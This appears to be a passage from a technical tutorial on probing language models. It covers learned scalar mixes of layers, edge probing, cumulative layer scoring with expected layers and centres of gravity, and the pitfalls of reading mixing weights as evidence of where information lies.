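Peters and colleagues compared the weighted sum of layers with the top layer alone on three tasks. In SQuAD, the model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in semantic role labelling (SRL), it identifies who did what to whom. The scores are F1 for SQuAD and SRL and accuracy for SNLI, all on development data.

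| Input from ELMo | SQuAD | SNLI | SRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 88.1 | 81.6 |
| Top layer only | 84.7 | 89.1 | 84.1 |
| Near-average ($\lambda = 1$) | 85.0 | 89.3 | 84.6 |
| Free weights ($\lambda = 0.001$) | 85.2 | 89.5 | 84.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using ELMo at all. On SQuAD, the top layer alone added 3.9 points, averaging the layers added another 0.3, and learning the weights added 0.2. The pattern was similar but weaker with CoVe, an older set of vectors from a translation network, where averaging the layers raised SNLI accuracy from 88.2 to 88.7 and the SRL score by only 0.1.

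Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Alternative Weighting Schemes for ELMo Embeddings*, object that the ELMo comparison used development data and a single random seed. On another task, sentiment classification, they had seen scores change by up to 1.5 points when only the seed changed. SNLI scores are much less noisy. Peters and colleagues report a test accuracy of 88.7 ± 0.17 over five seeds, so the 0.4 gap between the top layer and the free weights is unlikely to be chance alone, but the 0.2 gap between the average and the free weights could easily be. The order is the same on all three tasks, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

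To explain the gain, Peters and colleagues tested the two recurrent layers separately. A linear probe for part of speech scored 97.3% on the first and 96.8% on the second. For word sense, they averaged the vectors of each sense in a training corpus and gave every new word the sense with the nearest average. Here the second layer did better, with an F1 of 69.0 against 67.4. (Always choosing a word's first dictionary sense scored 65.9.)

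They took this as why including all the layers matters. The results show that the best layer depends on the task, but one could handle that by choosing a different single layer for each task. Mixing has an advantage only if one task needs information that no single layer provides in a convenient form, and neither test measures that.

The learned weights are a reason to doubt that the top layer is the right comparison. When Peters and colleagues fed the mix into the bottom of the task network, the first recurrent layer had the largest weight, by a wide margin for SQuAD and coreference (working out which phrases refer to the same thing). For some tasks, they added a second mix near the network's output, where the weights were more even but slightly higher for the lower layers.

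The same pattern appeared in other kinds of network. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained weighted sums of the layers in a four-layer recurrent network, a six-layer transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network. Wherever the weights varied appreciably, the largest was on a layer below the top one. The weights for semantic role labeling (SRL) were nearly equal, but only because of a penalty on them, without which training was unstable. Nearly equal weights therefore don't necessarily mean that the layers are equally useful.

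### Comparing the mix with a better single layer

Reimers and Gurevych ran the missing comparison, using ten random seeds for every result. In their first experiment, a recurrent network took only ELMo vectors as input and labelled words or phrases in eight datasets. In the second, more elaborate networks combined ELMo with other word vectors on five datasets. The table shows the test scores averaged over the datasets in each experiment.

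| Input from ELMo | ELMo alone (8 datasets) | With other vectors (5 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 74.9 | 79.5 |
| First recurrent layer | 76.9 | 80.4 |
| Second recurrent layer | 75.7 | 80.1 |
| All three, concatenated | 76.8 | 80.5 |
| All three, plain average | 76.7 | 80.3 |
| All three, learned mix | 76.8 | 80.5 |
| Layer 0 and first recurrent layer, learned mix | 77.0 | 80.6 |

In the first experiment, the learned mix beat the top layer by more than a point, but it didn't beat the first recurrent layer, which scored higher than the mix on seven of the eight datasets. Much of the apparent benefit of mixing therefore came from not relying on the top layer. Learned weights were no better than a plain average either. Each scored higher on four datasets, and none of the differences were significant. In the second experiment, most differences between methods were too small to be significant.

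The exception was GENIA, a dataset of biomedical names, where the learned mix scored 73.1 and the first recurrent layer 72.1. Layer 0 scored 72.8 there, more than either recurrent layer, presumably because the spelling of a protein's name is quite informative. We would expect mixing to help on a task like this, where spelling and context both provide evidence.

Concatenation and the learned weighted sum performed equally well in both experiments, so using the same layer weights for all 1,024 dimensions did not hurt performance on average. This may not hold for linear probes, because the network that read these vectors could transform them further.

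A mix that left out the top layer had the best average. Reimers and Gurevych explain that the penalised softmax weights can't drop to zero, so a harmful layer always stays in the sum. Softmax weights can get arbitrarily close to zero, but the penalty discourages this. They also thought of this mix after seeing how poorly the top layer did, and they tested it on the same datasets, so its lead of about 0.1 over the first recurrent layer in the first experiment is weak evidence. A more certain advantage is that four of the task networks trained 19% to 44% faster without the top layer to compute.

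### Variants of the mix

Replacing the softmax with a function called sparsemax lets a layer's weight reach exactly zero. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every raw number and sets negative results to zero:

$$s_\ell = \max(r_\ell - \tau, 0)$$

Sparsemax chooses the threshold $\tau$ so that the weights sum to one. With the raw numbers from the earlier example (0, 1.10 and 0), $\tau$ is 0.10, and the middle layer gets a weight of 1 instead of the 0.6 it gets with softmax. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* uses sparsemax for a probe with a small neural network on top, because softmax weights tended to spread thinly over many layers.

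Layer dropout keeps the classifier from depending on any one layer. Kondratyuk and Straka (2019), in *75 Languages, 1 Model*, used it in UDify, a system that predicts parts of speech, word features, dictionary forms and sentence structure in 75 languages. At every training step, each layer's score has a 10% chance of being set to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that layer's weight zero and shares its weight among the other layers. For example, if three layers had weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and the middle one dropped out, the other two would rise to 0.5 each.

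UDify learns a separate weighted sum of the 12 layers of BERT, an early transformer, for each of its four tasks. Its accuracy for dictionary forms, averaged over 89 collections of annotated text, was 90.4%, compared with 89.0% for one learned weighted sum shared by all the tasks and 88.7% for a plain sum. For parts of speech, the figures were 93.4%, 93.1% and 93.0%. Using separate weights for each task improved accuracy more than learning shared weights did. The weights for all four tasks favoured the last three layers, and those for dictionary forms and word features also gave weight to the first three, which makes sense for tasks that depend on spelling.

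Kondratyuk and Straka trained BERT together with the layer mixes. Giving each task its own mix may have helped the four tasks share a network that was changing during training, a difficulty that doesn't arise when probing a frozen model. Kondratyuk and Straka also didn't compare the mixes with a single layer.

Another variant lets the mixing weights depend on the input, as attention across layers does. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, tried this on a model that turns text into vectors for search. A small neural network took the average of the last layer's hidden states and produced mixing weights for the last four layers. A linear probe on this mix is no longer equivalent to a linear probe on the concatenated layers, because each layer's block of probe weights changes with the input, although the blocks are still all multiples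 of one vector.

Mohr and colleagues gained very little from mixing layers. After fine-tuning on dictionary data, their model ranked the right definition of a term in its top ten results 65.4% of the time using only the last layer, 65.1% with the same fixed mix for all inputs, and 65.9% with input-dependent weights. Each figure comes from a single seed. They point out that the last layer was already by far the best for matching phrases before fine-tuning, because the model's earlier training had concentrated the useful signal there. At that stage, replacing the last layer with a weighted average of the last four cut the success rate from 55.2% to 39.2%. They caution that mixing might still help on a model without that earlier training.

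The weights can also differ between groups of dimensions, with each group having its own signed weight per layer. With one group, the probe is a scalar mix with signed weights, and with as many groups as dimensions, it can match any concatenated probe. In each of the 23 blocks that Han and colleagues tested in their language models, making all groups share the same weights raised prediction error more than making all tokens share them. If probes behave similarly, separate weights for groups of dimensions would be a better use of extra parameters than weights that change with the input.

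### A current example

Researchers still use scalar mixes on recent models. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), a study of analogies, compares a learned mix over all the layers of LLaMA 3 with probes on single layers. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) use a mix in HydraQE, a system that predicts how good a human judge would find a translation of speech, given the original audio and the proposed translation but no correct translation.

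The audio and the translation both go through Qwen3-ASR, a speech recognition model with 28 layers. At each token, the system combines the model's 29 hidden states, including layer 0, using sparsemax weights. Since each token in Qwen3-ASR can draw only on earlier ones, a small transformer then processes the combined vectors in both directions, so that information can pass both ways between the audio and the translation. The system then condenses the result into one vector, from which three small networks predict three kinds of quality score.

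Equal weighting would give each hidden state a weight of about 0.034. After training, layers 16 to 24 had larger weights than that, and the lowest and highest layers received almost no weight. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier suggest that the top layers specialise in predicting the next token, while the upper-middle ones carry more of the meaning. Layers 16 to 24 lie between 57% and 86% of the model's depth. This range includes the depths of 60% and 80% that Odonnat and colleagues and Bakker and Louizos chose for single-layer probes on other models.

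HydraQE's rankings of individual translations agreed with human judges' rankings slightly more than those of the best competing baseline did, with an average rank correlation of 0.291 against 0.285, even though that baseline worked from text. The weighted sum of layers may have contributed little to this result. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier give no result for a version that reads only one layer, such as layer 20. They also trained small matrices added inside Qwen3-ASR while its original weights stayed frozen, which could have made a single layer good enough.

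## Adding layers one at a time: edge probing and cumulative scoring

A probe on a scalar mix reads every layer at once, so its score doesn't show how many layers it needed. Cumulative scoring tests this by training a series of probes, where the first reads only layer 0, the next reads layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top of the network. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used it to argue that BERT processes a sentence's grammar in lower layers than its meaning. Their probes came from an earlier project on a test format called edge probing.

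### Edge probing

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, designed edge probing to find out what information hidden states contain that ordinary word vectors do not. They broke linguistic analyses of sentences into separate pieces, each with one or two spans of text and one or more labels. The probe predicts the labels from the hidden states inside the spans. For example, in "I eat strawberry ice cream", the spans are "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", and the label is A1, which here marks the thing eaten.

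The same format covers eight kinds of task:

| Task | Example, with spans in brackets | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | it is a global [brand] | noun |
| Constituents | it [is a global brand] | verb phrase |
| Dependencies | [Atmosphere] is always [fun] | subject |
| Entities | The important thing about [Disney] | organisation |
| Semantic roles | I [eat] [strawberry ice cream] | A1 |
| Coreference | [Disney] is that [it] is a global brand | same entity |
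| Proto-roles | [It] [endorsed] the White House strategy | awareness, existed afterwards |
| Relations | The [burst] has been caused by water hammer [pressure] | cause and effect |

A dependency label gives the grammatical relation between a word and the word it attaches to. Proto-role labels describe properties of a participant in an event, such as whether it was aware of what was happening, and several can apply to the same participant.

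The probe receives the correct spans and only has to label them. Its scores therefore aren't comparable with those of complete systems, which have the harder task of finding the spans as well. Training data ranges from about 2.1 million labelled spans for part of speech to fewer than 8,000 examples each for relations and the larger of two proto-role datasets.

The probe first multiplies each hidden state in a span by a learned matrix, which shortens it to 256 numbers. Each of the two spans has its own matrix, so the probe can look for different things in a verb and in its object. If $u_i$ is the shortened vector for token $i$, the probe then condenses the span into one vector $r$:

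$$r = \sum_{i \in \text{span}} a_i u_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot u_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{span}} e^{q \cdot u_j}}$$

The learned vector $q$ determines which tokens count most. In "strawberry ice cream", for example, most of the weight might go to "cream". The probe then joins the vectors for the two spans and passes them through a small neural network, which gives each possible label its own probability.

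The sums cover only tokens inside the spans, so the probe gets no direct input from the rest of the sentence. To label "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", it can use the words themselves and any context the larger network has already added to their hidden states. However, this kind of probe is not linear, and Hewitt and Liang showed that a small neural network can get high scores by memorising words. A baseline that is given the words without their context is therefore essential.

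### What context adds

The main baseline is the same probe trained on layer 0 alone. For ELMo, the average F1 was 75.4 at layer 0 and 84.4 with a scalar mix of all three layers. The improvement was 15.4 points for constituents and 13.6 for dependencies, but only 4.7 and 1.0 on the two proto-role datasets. Tenney and colleagues concluded that models of this kind encode syntax better than meaning.

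Many relations are easy to guess from a single word, such as "caused", so their gain of 22.1 points may be less of an exception than it looks. When the researchers gave the layer-0 probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence, it recovered more than 70% of that gain.

Another baseline let the probe combine the layer-0 vectors of neighbouring words. With one extra word on each side, it closed 72% of the average gap between layer 0 and full ELMo, and with two it closed 79%. Most of ELMo's gain over layer 0 was therefore available from a word's immediate neighbours. ELMo also captured some longer-range information, since its dependency score fell by only 7 points between adjacent words and words eight tokens apart, while the neighbouring-word baselines' scores fell rapidly.

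The researchers also replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. This version still beat layer 0 alone, because a random network mixes some context into each vector, but the trained weights accounted for more than 70% of the full model's improvement over layer 0.

The edge probing experiments compared two ways of combining layers in BERT and in GPT, an early transformer that reads from left to right. One joined layer 0 to the top layer, and the other used a scalar mix of all layers. The table gives the average F1 over the tasks.

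| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 0 joined to top layer | Scalar mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (12 layers) | 73.0 | 83.2 | 84.4 |
| BERT-base (12 layers) | 75.1 | 84.8 | 86.3 |
| BERT-large (24 layers) | 75.2 | 84.2 | 87.3 |

The mix did better on average for all three models, although its vector is only half as long. On BERT-large, it raised the constituent score from 80.1 to 87.0, but the part-of-speech score only from 96.5 to 96.9. On GPT, it slightly lowered the scores for entities, relations and proto-roles.

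Tenney and colleagues attribute the improvement to useful information in the middle layers. This is plausible, especially since BERT-large did worse than BERT-base when the probe used only the top layer and layer 0. But as in the original ELMo experiments, the comparison doesn't include a probe on a well-chosen single layer.

### Scoring each added layer

Before neural networks became common, language software often worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, the next used the tags to parse the sentence, and later ones found names, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney, Das and Pavlick wanted to know whether BERT, which was not designed as a pipeline, had learned similar steps in a similar order.

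They did not want to rely on a separate probe for each layer, since information may be spread over several layers or lost in later ones. Their probe number $\ell$ instead reads a scalar mix of layer $\ell$ and everything below it:

$$h_{\text{mix}}^{(\ell)} = \gamma \sum_{k=0}^{\ell} s_k h_k$$

Each probe is trained from scratch with its own mixing weights. For BERT-large, that means 25 probes per task, or 200 for eight tasks. Each probe has only one more parameter than the last, so the larger size alone is unlikely to explain a higher score.

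If $S_\ell$ is the score of probe $\ell$, the differential score of layer $\ell$ is the gain from adding it:

$$\Delta_\ell = S_\ell - S_{\ell-1}$$

The differential score differs from the score of a probe trained on layer $\ell$ alone. A layer can encode a property very clearly and still have a differential score of zero if the probe could already predict the property equally well from the layers below. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports experiments that used both kinds of probe at every layer of a Dutch and a multilingual version of BERT, which makes it possible to distinguish layers that lack a property from layers that encode it but add nothing new.

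Adding a layer sometimes lowered the score, particularly in the last one or two layers, even though the probe could avoid this by giving the new layer a weight close to zero. Tenney, Das and Pavlick explain that a new layer can bring distracting features, to which the probe overfits. A differential score therefore depends on both what the layer contains and how well the probe learns.

### Two average layers

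The expected layer summarises the gains in one number. It is the average layer number, weighted by the differential scores:

$$E_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

The centre of gravity does the same for the mixing weights of the last probe, which reads all the layers:

$$E_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

It needs no denominator, because the mixing weights already sum to one.

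Suppose a model has four layers above the embedding, its five probes score 70, 80, 86, 88 and 88, and the mixing weights come from the last probe.

| Layer | Score | Gain | Layer × gain | Mixing weight | Layer × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | – | – | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 86 | 6 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 88 | 2 | 6 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
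| Sum | | 18 | 28 | 1 | 2.50 |

The expected layer is 28 / 18 = 1.56, and the centre of gravity is 2.50.

If the scores were accuracies on 1,000 cases, and no probe got a case wrong that an earlier one got right, then 700 cases would need only layer 0, 100 would need layer 1, 60 would need layer 2, 20 would need layer 3, and 120 would stay wrong. The expected layer, 1.56, would be the average layer needed by the 180 cases that the probes first get right above layer 0. With real data this is only approximate, because probes do get some cases wrong that earlier ones got right and because, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick point out, F1, their actual measure, isn't an average over cases.

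The expected layer leaves out whatever the probe can already do at layer 0, which may be most of the task. In edge probing of BERT-large, the part-of-speech score was 88.1 at layer 0 and 96.9 with the full mix, so the expected layer for this task describes only where the 8.8-point gain came from.

The two averages also come from different data. Mixing weights are parameters of the probe, and training sets them to minimise error on the training examples. They show which layers the probe uses most when all of them are available, and they stay the same regardless of the test sentences. Differential scores have to come from held-out evaluation data, because a gain on the training examples could be due to memorisation. They show how many layers a probe needs to label new text correctly.

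### The order of tasks in BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick obtained these averages for the 24-layer BERT-large:

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Dependencies | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Entities | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Semantic roles | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Proto-roles | 9.93 | 12.72 |
| Relations | 9.40 | 12.83 |

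"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" concludes that BERT represents the steps of the traditional pipeline in the expected order: part of speech, parsing, entities, semantic roles and then coreference. The paper reports the same general order in the 12-layer BERT-base, with each task at roughly the same relative depth.

The expected layers fit the pipeline order well. The main exception is that entities come before dependencies, whereas a pipeline would usually parse the sentence first. The centres of gravity fit much less well. Part of speech is still first and coreference last, but dependencies come slightly after semantic roles, and proto-roles and relations have the lowest values after part of speech. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) calculated a correlation with the pipeline order of 0.93 for the expected layers but only 0.32 for the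 centres of gravity. They consider the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive.

Proto-roles and relations have low centres of gravity because their mixing weights are nearly flat. Equal weights on all 25 hidden states would give exactly 12. To measure how far the weights for each task were from equal, Tenney, Das and Pavlick used the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution:

$$K(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell \log\big((L+1)\, s_\ell\big)$$

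This is zero when all the weights are equal and rises as they concentrate on fewer layers. It was also calculated for the differential scores. In general, both the weights and the differential scores were more concentrated for syntactic tasks than for tasks about meaning. For proto-roles and relations, the scores improved gradually through nearly all the layers.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick leave open whether this is because BERT lacks a good representation of these properties or because information about meaning is inherently harder to localise. Small gains are also difficult to measure. On the larger proto-role dataset, the edge-probing score for BERT-large rose from 79.6 at layer 0 to 85.8 with the full mix. That averages about 0.26 points per layer over 24 layers, while the 95% confidence interval for a single score was about ±1. Probes tested on the same examples share some of that error,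 so the gains are measured more precisely than the interval suggests, but I would not read much into the gain at any one layer for this task.

### Why the gains come early and the weights late

For every task in the table, the centre of gravity is higher than the expected layer, often much higher. For many tasks, the largest gains come in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20.

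Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to shortcuts. A probe can predict many labels from shallow statistics, such as which words tend to appear together, using only a few layers. Harder cases may need many more layers, but they are less common, so they add less to the score. For entities, for example, many cases needed only layer 1, but smaller improvements continued into much higher layers, perhaps because some distinctions, such as that between a place and an organisation, need more context.

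When the weights were highly concentrated, the largest ones were on or just after the last layers that still improved the score. In the invented example above, that is layer 3, which has the largest weight even though it adds only 2 points.

Because the residual stream can carry information forward from early layers, a probe with access to all the layers may get both the easy and the hard cases from a late one. It then doesn't need a large weight on layer 1, even if most cases first became solvable there. A late centre of gravity is therefore compatible with an early expected layer.

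The shortcut explanation predicts that harder examples have a higher expected layer. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) provides some support. It repeated the measurements on BERT-base for seven of the tasks and grouped the examples by the distance in tokens that the labelled spans covered. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as longer examples were included. The paper reproduced the original findings but disputes the pipeline interpretation, because the order of the tasks can change with the lengths of the examples.

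### Labels that change between layers

The averages are over whole datasets, and results for individual sentences can differ. Tenney, Das and Pavlick collected the predictions of every probe in the series for sentences from OntoNotes, a corpus with labels for five of the tasks. They looked for ambiguous sentences because most labels are uninteresting to follow. A word like "the", for example, is almost always a determiner.

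One example sentence began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". "Toronto" usually refers to a city, and the probes on the lower layers labelled it as a place. Between layers 3 and 7, the prediction changed to organisation, which is correct because "toronto" here means a sports team. The semantic role had settled earlier, by layer 2 or 3, when the probes identified "toronto" as the thing that someone "smoked", or beat.

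In a strict pipeline, the entity label would come first and the semantic role would build on it. Here the entity label changed after the role was clear, and Tenney, Das and Pavlick suggest that BERT used the role to revise the label. They conclude that BERT follows the pipeline order on average but can depart from it on individual sentences.

Another sentence began "china today blacked out a cnn interview". The probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. The part of speech changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label to organisation in layers 4 and 5, as if "china today" were the name of a broadcaster. In layers 6 to 9, the probes also began to label "china today" as the agent of "blacked out". But the sentence can equally mean that China blacked out the interview that day, so a change in a later layer isn't necessarily a correction.

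These examples show the order in which the labels became decodable, but not whether one caused the other. BERT could have used the same words to work out the role and the entity type separately, with the entity type taking more layers. Each prediction also comes from a different probe, so part of a change between layers could come from differences in how the probes were trained. To test whether the role led to the new entity label, researchers would need to intervene on the hidden states that carry the role.

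### Cumulative gains without a trained probe

The differential score and the expected layer can be applied to any score that changes with depth. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, used them without training a probe. They hid each of 55,590 tokens in a collection of English web reviews, one at a time, and fed the hidden state from each layer of BERT-base into BERT's output layer, which predicts the missing word. They then counted how often the prediction was the original word and how often it at least had the right part of speech.

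The expected layer was 3.68 for predicting the right part of speech and 5.22 for predicting the right word. Equal gains in all 12 layers would give 6.5. Aoyama and Schneider take this to support the view that syntax is concentrated in lower layers while meaning is more spread out. The result is useful because it doesn't depend on a trained probe, which could have memorised the labels. But predicting the exact word is a stricter test than predicting any word with the same part of speech, so we would expect it to take more layers even if BERT had no separate stages for syntax and meaning.

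The results also varied more between types of word than between the two measures. For the exact word, the expected layer was 3.11 for determiners such as "the", 7.53 for nouns and 8.05 for proper nouns. There are few determiners to choose from, so a prediction can be right with little context. Aoyama and Schneider acknowledge another possible cause of the low scores in the lower layers. BERT's training fits the output layer only to the top hidden state, so a lower layer could hold the information in a form that the output layer can't use.

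Their method also differs from the original in that each prediction uses one layer, rather than a mix of that layer and those below it. A gain therefore means that the new layer is easier for the output layer to use than the previous one, not that it adds information the lower layers lacked.

Researchers still cite the order that Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported. *When Models Know More Than They Say* gives it as a reason for comparing layers in LLaMA 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) repeats the general view that lower layers are better for word-level syntax and higher layers for sentence-level syntax and meaning. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) is more sceptical, saying that such work has largely fallen out of use because earlier methods could not disentangle their results.

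## Whether mixing weights show which layers hold the information

Researchers often infer from a plot of mixing weights that layers with larger weights hold more information about the task. Testing this requires a measure of information that doesn't depend on the weights. The obvious one is the held-out score of a probe trained on each layer alone.

Speech researchers commonly use mixing weights to infer which layers hold the information. *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions* (2024) uses learned weights to decide which layers contain important information for a task, and cites nine earlier works for the practice. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, make the weaker claim that a probe is more likely to use information from a layer with a higher weight. This could be true even if the weights don't show which layers hold the information,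 since a probe may rely on one of several layers that would have served equally well.

### Evidence that the weights mean something

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* gives some of the best evidence that mixing weights show which layers hold the information. It reports probes for four tasks on BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and on multilingual BERT. The probes had no information about layer order, but the weights mostly formed smooth curves when plotted in that order. For part of speech and dependencies, the researchers used two Dutch datasets with the same kind of labels but different genres of text, and the curves were mostly the same for both. For part of speech, the largest weights and the best scores were both in layers 5 to 9.

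Getting the same curves on a second corpus makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the curves could also repeat because of something fixed in the model, such as the typical size of the hidden states at each layer. A better test keeps the model and the text the same and changes only the labels.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych ran a test of this kind with semantic roles. They used English sentences with three sets of role labels:

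- PropBank numbers the roles, with labels such as Arg0 and Arg1.
- VerbNet has about 30 named roles, such as Agent, and groups verbs into classes that behave alike.
- FrameNet groups words by the situation they describe, and its roles are specific to that situation, such as Buyer and Seller.

Each probe took as input multilingual BERT's hidden states for a verb and one of its arguments (a word for someone or something involved in the event). Edge probing normally uses one scalar mix for both spans, but Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained one for the verb and another for the argument. They also removed the probe's hidden layer, which makes it less able to learn the task by itself.

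The mixing weights for the argument were concentrated on much the same layers as in a probe for dependencies, whichever labels the probe had to predict. The weights for the verb depended on the labels. With PropBank labels, they also resembled the weights for dependencies. With VerbNet and FrameNet labels, they shifted towards the lower layers that probes for a word's identity and dictionary form used. This makes sense, because VerbNet and FrameNet roles depend on which group the verb belongs to.

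In German, by contrast, the verb weights for PropBank looked like those for VerbNet and FrameNet. German PropBank labels have a different history. Annotators first labelled the text with FrameNet, and others later converted those labels to PropBank, so the numbered roles are consistent within each FrameNet situation. Kuznetsov and Gurevych think this consistency encouraged the probe to learn groups of verbs. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, but the history of the labels is documented.

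All the English role probes read the same hidden states, so differences in the size or similarity of the layers can't explain why the weights differed between label sets. This is good evidence that the weights reflect the task, but weaker evidence that lower layers encode the sense of a verb. The English data had 189 FrameNet role labels and only five PropBank ones, so simply recognising the verb and learning which roles go with it could help a FrameNet probe more than a PropBank one.

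Mixing weights can also be checked against a model designed so that some of the information enters at a known layer. *Progressive Residual Extraction based Pre-training for Speech Representation Learning* (2024) describes a speech model with a component, inserted at a chosen layer, that extracts the speaker's characteristics. When the researchers trained a weighted sum to identify speakers, nearly all the weight went to that layer. For speech recognition, the weights were much like those for HuBERT, an ordinary speech model. So the weights can show where information is when one layer is clearly the best source of it, but in most networks the information is spread over many similar layers.

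### The size of the hidden states

Suppose that every number in the hidden state at one layer becomes $c$ times as large. The layer holds exactly the same information as before, and dividing its mixing weight by $c$ restores its contribution to the sum:

$$\frac{s_\ell}{c}\,(c\,h_\ell) = s_\ell h_\ell$$

The weights then no longer add up to one, so the softmax raises all of them in proportion, and the scale factor $\gamma$ shrinks to compensate. The only change to the softmax's inputs is that $\log c$ is subtracted from one of them. The plot of the probe's weights changes even though its predictions stay the same.

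For example, if the hidden states of two layers have norms (lengths) of 1 and 10, the layers need weights of 10/11 and 1/11, or about 0.91 and 0.09, to contribute equally to the sum. Someone looking at a plot of these weights would conclude that the first layer matters ten times as much.

In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) found that this problem occurs in practice. They measured the norms of the hidden states for 500 tokens in BERT and in XLNet, a transformer trained to predict words in varying orders. The norms were similar at all layers in BERT but varied greatly in XLNet, where the norm at layer 0 was far smaller than at any other layer.

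Fayyaz and colleagues used this to dispute an earlier result for coreference. In *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained probes with several methods of condensing a span into one vector. With the two methods that worked best for XLNet, layer 0 had the largest mixing weight, which Toshniwal and colleagues called odd. Coreference depends heavily on context, and layer 0 has none. According to Fayyaz and colleagues, the large weight only makes up for layer 0's small norm and does not show how much information the layer holds.

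This is probably part of the explanation, but two details suggest it isn't all of it. Fayyaz and colleagues measured the smaller version of XLNet, while the odd weights came from the larger one. Toshniwal and colleagues also plotted the weights for a third method, which reads only the first and last tokens of a span, and layer 0 did not have the largest weight for that method. All three methods used the same hidden states, so the norms of those states can't account for the difference between them.

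Fayyaz and colleagues say that normalising the hidden states before mixing them makes the weights more reliable, especially for XLNet. For their own comparison of models, however, they abandoned mixing weights and trained a separate probe on each layer. (Those probes still placed XLNet's linguistic information in earlier layers than BERT's.)

The clearest example of a misleading weight comes from speech models. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) reports that in the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, the last layer had very small values and an extremely large weight. But when the researchers tested the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 by itself, it had no useful information. They infer that the weights both even out the scale of the layers and pick out the informative ones.

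It is unclear why a probe would give a large weight to a layer with nothing useful in it, but one possible reason is that this weighted sum has no scaling factor $\gamma$. If 90% of the weight goes to a layer whose values are almost zero, the other layers keep their proportions but the whole sum becomes about a tenth as large. The probe could therefore use that layer to control the size of the sum.

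Scale can also push the weights the other way. Suppose that layer B holds the same vector as layer A, but ten times as large. The mix is then

$$s_A h_A + s_B h_B = (s_A + 10\,s_B)\,h_A$$

The probe can make the same predictions with any split of weight between the two layers. If it has an L2 penalty on its own weights and no free $\gamma$, training favors putting all the weight on layer B, because that gives the mix the largest norm and lets the probe's own weights be smaller. So a layer with a norm of 10 may get a weight of 0.09 in one case and nearly 1 in another, and multiplying each weight by the layer's norm will not always correct the plot.

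Making the layers the same size before training is safer. *BERTphone* (2019) interprets its weights without correction because its network applies layer normalisation to every layer. Its weights for recognising speakers were mostly on the earlier layers, while its weights for recognising languages were spread over all ten. The paper points out that this fits the tasks, since pitch helps identify a speaker but a language also has typical sequences of sounds.

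A correction applied after training has to account for everything that affects the size of the vector a layer adds to the sum. In *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (2024), the layers of one model had different widths, so the researchers passed each through a learned matrix before adding them up. They then multiplied each mixing weight by the norm of its matrix. This corrects for a matrix that enlarges its input, but not for inputs that were already large. Multiplying each weight by the average norm of the vector that enters the sum would correct for both.

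Normalising the layers makes their hidden states equal only in total length. The probe uses each layer's component along a single direction, $v$, which may be large in one layer and tiny in another. Two layers can therefore separate the cases equally well but need different weights to contribute equally.

### Similar layers can trade weight

Redundancy causes a separate problem that normalisation doesn't solve. As with a concatenated probe, if two layers hold the same vector, the data can determine only the sum of their weights. If that sum is 0.4, the weights could be 0.4 and 0, 0.2 each, or 0.1 and 0.3, and the predictions would be identical.

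Neighbouring layers in a residual stream are close to this case. If $\Delta_{\ell+1}$ is what layer $\ell+1$ adds to the stream, then

$$s_\ell h_\ell + s_{\ell+1} h_{\ell+1} = (s_\ell + s_{\ell+1})\,h_\ell + s_{\ell+1}\,\Delta_{\ell+1}$$

Only the second term depends on how the two layers divide the weight between them. Suppose $\Delta_{15}$ is a twentieth as long as $h_{14}$, and the weights of layers 14 and 15 change from 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.05 and 0.25. The peak in the plot moves from layer 14 to layer 15, but the mix (before $\gamma$) changes by only 0.2 × 1/20, or 1% of the length of $h_{14}$.

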